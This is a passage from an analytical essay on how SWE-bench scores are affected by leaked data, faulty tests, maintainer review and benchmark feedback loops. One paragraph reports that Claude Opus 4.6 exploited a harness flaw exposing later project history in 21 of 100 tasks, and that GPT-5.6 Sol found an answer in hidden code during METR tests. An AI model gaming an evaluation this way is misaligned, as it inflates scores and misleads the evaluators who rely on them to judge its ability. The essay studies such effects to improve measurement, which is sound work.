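| GPT-5.1, Verified | 44.6 per cent | 36.2 per cent | 62 per cent |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Verified | 46.8 per cent | 35.6 per cent | 76 per cent |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, 300 Verified tasks | 56.7 per cent | 42.3 per cent | 81 per cent |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 110 newer tasks | 17.3 per cent | 17.3 per cent | 8 per cent |

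The disguise lowered Verified scores by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The largest drop was on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so it isn't typical. GPT-5.4-mini solved 19 of the 110 newer tasks (17.3 per cent) both with and without the disguise, which suggests that the disguise doesn't simply make the work harder. But 19 is a small number. If the model had lost the same proportion of its successes on the newer tasks as on Verified, it would have solved only four or five fewer, and chance could easily mask a difference that small.

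Most of the drop came from the new names, while rewording the issue lowered scores by at most 2 points. The new names would also remove the advantage of a model that had learned Django from its code and manuals, even if it had never seen the test problem. A programmer who uses Django would want the model to have that knowledge. The drop therefore measures familiarity with the projects, which includes knowledge of leaked answers. An earlier study by Liang and colleagues, summarised in *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), is consistent with this. Models recalled file paths up to 76 per cent of the time for the benchmark, but also up to 53 per cent of the time for files outside it.

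GPT-5.4-mini scored 29.5 points lower on the newer tasks than on Verified, but only 11.2 points lower on a disguised version of Verified. The newer tasks are probably harder, so simply comparing scores on old and new tasks would exaggerate the effect of leaks. These experiments also do not show how much leaks contributed to the rise in scores over time. Measuring that would require testing older models on the disguised tasks as well.

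*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes seeing the test questions from practising many others of the same type. A model that has seen three school maths problems has to work out the next one, but after training on 10,000 it may solve it by following a familiar pattern. New test questions would reveal memorised answers but not this kind of practice.

Developers can now get practice tasks in bulk. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) uses past repairs to generate new tasks in the style of SWE-bench, so the supply no longer depends on how fast programmers report bugs. Deng and colleagues tested SWE-smith-32B, a model trained on such material, on Pro's public set. It solved 6.8 per cent of the tasks, while Qwen-3 32B, a general model of the same size, solved 3.4 per cent. The two models may differ in other ways, so the result is only weak evidence of how much the training helped.

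METR tested whether project maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, would approve AI-written repairs that pass Verified's tests. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written repairs from three of Verified's projects without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 per cent. METR scaled the AI results to allow for this strictness. After that adjustment, the automatic scores still averaged 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' approval rate, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed the tests. Unlike human programmers, the models had no chance to respond to comments.

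If laboratories were training mainly to pass tests, automatic scores should also rise faster than approval. They rose 9.6 points a year faster, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that set records on release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. METR's data show a gap between passing tests and approval, but they are weak evidence on whether it is growing.

The tests were too lenient with some of the repairs that METR's maintainers rejected, passing code that didn't fix the fault or that broke other code. Other rejected repairs had poor style. Tests can also reject valid repairs, and these errors can be just as large. Deng and colleagues added written requirements and function names to SWE-bench Pro's tasks so that correct repairs would match the tests. When they removed these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9 to 8.4 per cent, which they attribute to tests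 rejecting valid solutions.

METR found that the tests had wrongly rejected a repair on only 1 of the 27 issues it checked, compared with OpenAI's 59.4 per cent, but the two used different kinds of samples. METR took failed repairs from several models, including older ones that presumably made many real mistakes, while OpenAI took problems that one strong model failed repeatedly.

A fixed set of faulty tests can lower every model's score and flatten the curve near the top, but it doesn't make scores rise by itself. The faults contribute to a rise when someone corrects the tests, as when GPT-4o's score doubled, or when models learn to satisfy requirements that nobody stated.

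The most direct evidence that models became more able comes from SWE-bench Pro's private tasks, whose fixes were not on the internet for models to learn. The best score on these tasks was 17.8 per cent in Deng's paper and 51.5 per cent by September 2026, according to Morph. Some of that gain may be due to Scale AI changing its harness between the two scores. Among runs that Morph lists under the earlier harness, the best score rose to 32.2 per cent, though those runs may also have had different limits on time and cost.

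The new harness may also have let models look up answers. Morph describes a user's report from March 2026 that the harness left each project's later history visible. Claude Opus 4.6 exploited this in 21 of 100 Pro tasks, much as GPT-5.6 Sol found an answer in hidden code during METR's tests. The harness's maintainers closed the report within a week, but Scale AI hasn't said which version of the harness it used. Some of the improvement on private code is very likely real, but nobody has shown how much.

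### A worn-out measure or a changed target

Goodhart's law describes most of this history. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote that in British monetary policy, statistical relations officials had relied on tended to break down once they used them for control. Similarly, a SWE-bench score may have tracked programming ability well until laboratories had strong reasons to raise the score itself. On this account, the ability people wanted to measure stays the same, but the score becomes a worse measure of it.

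The philosopher Ian Hacking described a stronger kind of feedback, the looping effect. When experts classify people, those people may change how they behave in response, and the experts then have to revise the category. For example, a psychiatric diagnosis can affect how patients understand and express their symptoms. Hacking contrasted this with classifying objects such as quarks, which don't respond to the label. A loop can arise with a language model even if the model doesn't react to being classified, because its developers use its score to guide how they build the next one.

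In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) argues that AI benchmarks produce such loops. Researchers first assume that success on a benchmark shows a broader capability. Developers then choose designs that do well on it, and people gradually come to equate the capability with what the benchmark can detect. The hard-to-test parts of the original idea drop out, and the field no longer notices that they are missing. Kalaitzidis distinguishes this from leaked data and from Goodhart's law because the target itself has changed. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) similarly argues that benchmarks shape what models appear to be.

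Kalaitzidis's worked example is a proposal for machines that learn autonomously, so it doesn't show whether the argument applies to SWE-bench. The benchmark's successors provide some evidence that it does. SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks and more languages, but keeps the same format of a described change, a body of code and hidden tests. It also gives models the requirements and function names. This makes the test fairer, but Deng and colleagues acknowledge that it also means Pro doesn't test whether a model can resolve an unclear request. Working out what a client wants is a large part of many programmers' jobs.

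However, the reasons for retiring Verified suggest that the target had not changed. OpenAI's engineers called tests faulty because they rejected repairs that worked, which would not have been a fault if "good at programming" had come to mean "passes SWE-bench". METR's maintainers also applied a standard that the tests didn't cover. And METR found that the main improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which the automatic score doesn't measure, so at least one developer was also improving its models at unmeasured parts of the job.

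The simpler account, that the measure became less useful as people used it, therefore explains Verified's retirement better. The looping account explains why Verified's replacement looked so similar to it, but convenience could also explain the similarity, because hidden tests make it easy to score thousands of repairs.

A later study could separate the two accounts. METR warns that maintainers' standards may shift as AI agents write and review more code. If new maintainers reviewed the same 296 repairs in a few years and accepted many that METR's reviewers had rejected, the standard for an acceptable repair would have moved towards what models produce. That would be a looping effect in Hacking's sense, provided the approval rate for the 47 human repairs rose less. Kalaitzidis, whose method derives benchmarks from a theory of the capability, says people should reject the method if ordinary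 benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions at least as well.

### What feedback does to a trend

Competition over a benchmark can end its trend, because scores approach the maximum, the remaining failures come mostly from faulty tasks, and laboratories stop reporting results. By 2026, OpenAI no longer considered SWE-bench Verified scores informative, even though other developers' scores kept rising. A forecast made in early 2025 by extending the Verified curve would therefore have predicted a number that OpenAI had stopped treating as informative. Forecasters couldn't continue the curve with SWE-bench Pro, because the best models scored over 70 per cent on Verified and about 23 per cent on Pro at the same time.

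Competition can also keep a trend going. As long as laboratories treat the score as a goal, they will pay for practice tasks, better harnesses and more attempts, and move effort to whatever is holding the score back. Suppose general progress adds 10 points a year and work aimed at the benchmark adds another 15. The score will rise by 25 points a year, and forecasts that extend the trend will be correct. When the laboratories turn to another test, growth will drop to 10 points a year, even though general progress hasn't slowed. Forecasters could not have predicted the drop from earlier scores alone. They would have needed to know what developers were trying to achieve.

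SWE-bench Pro's 858 held-out tasks could help measure this, since Scale AI reserved them to check whether models had overfitted to the public ones. Evaluators could run older and newer models on both sets with the same harness. If scores rose by 25 points a year on the public tasks but 10 on the held-out ones, leaks or tuning to the public set would explain the difference. If both scores rose by 25 points while maintainers' approval rate rose by 10, practice at passing hidden tests would be the more likely explanation.
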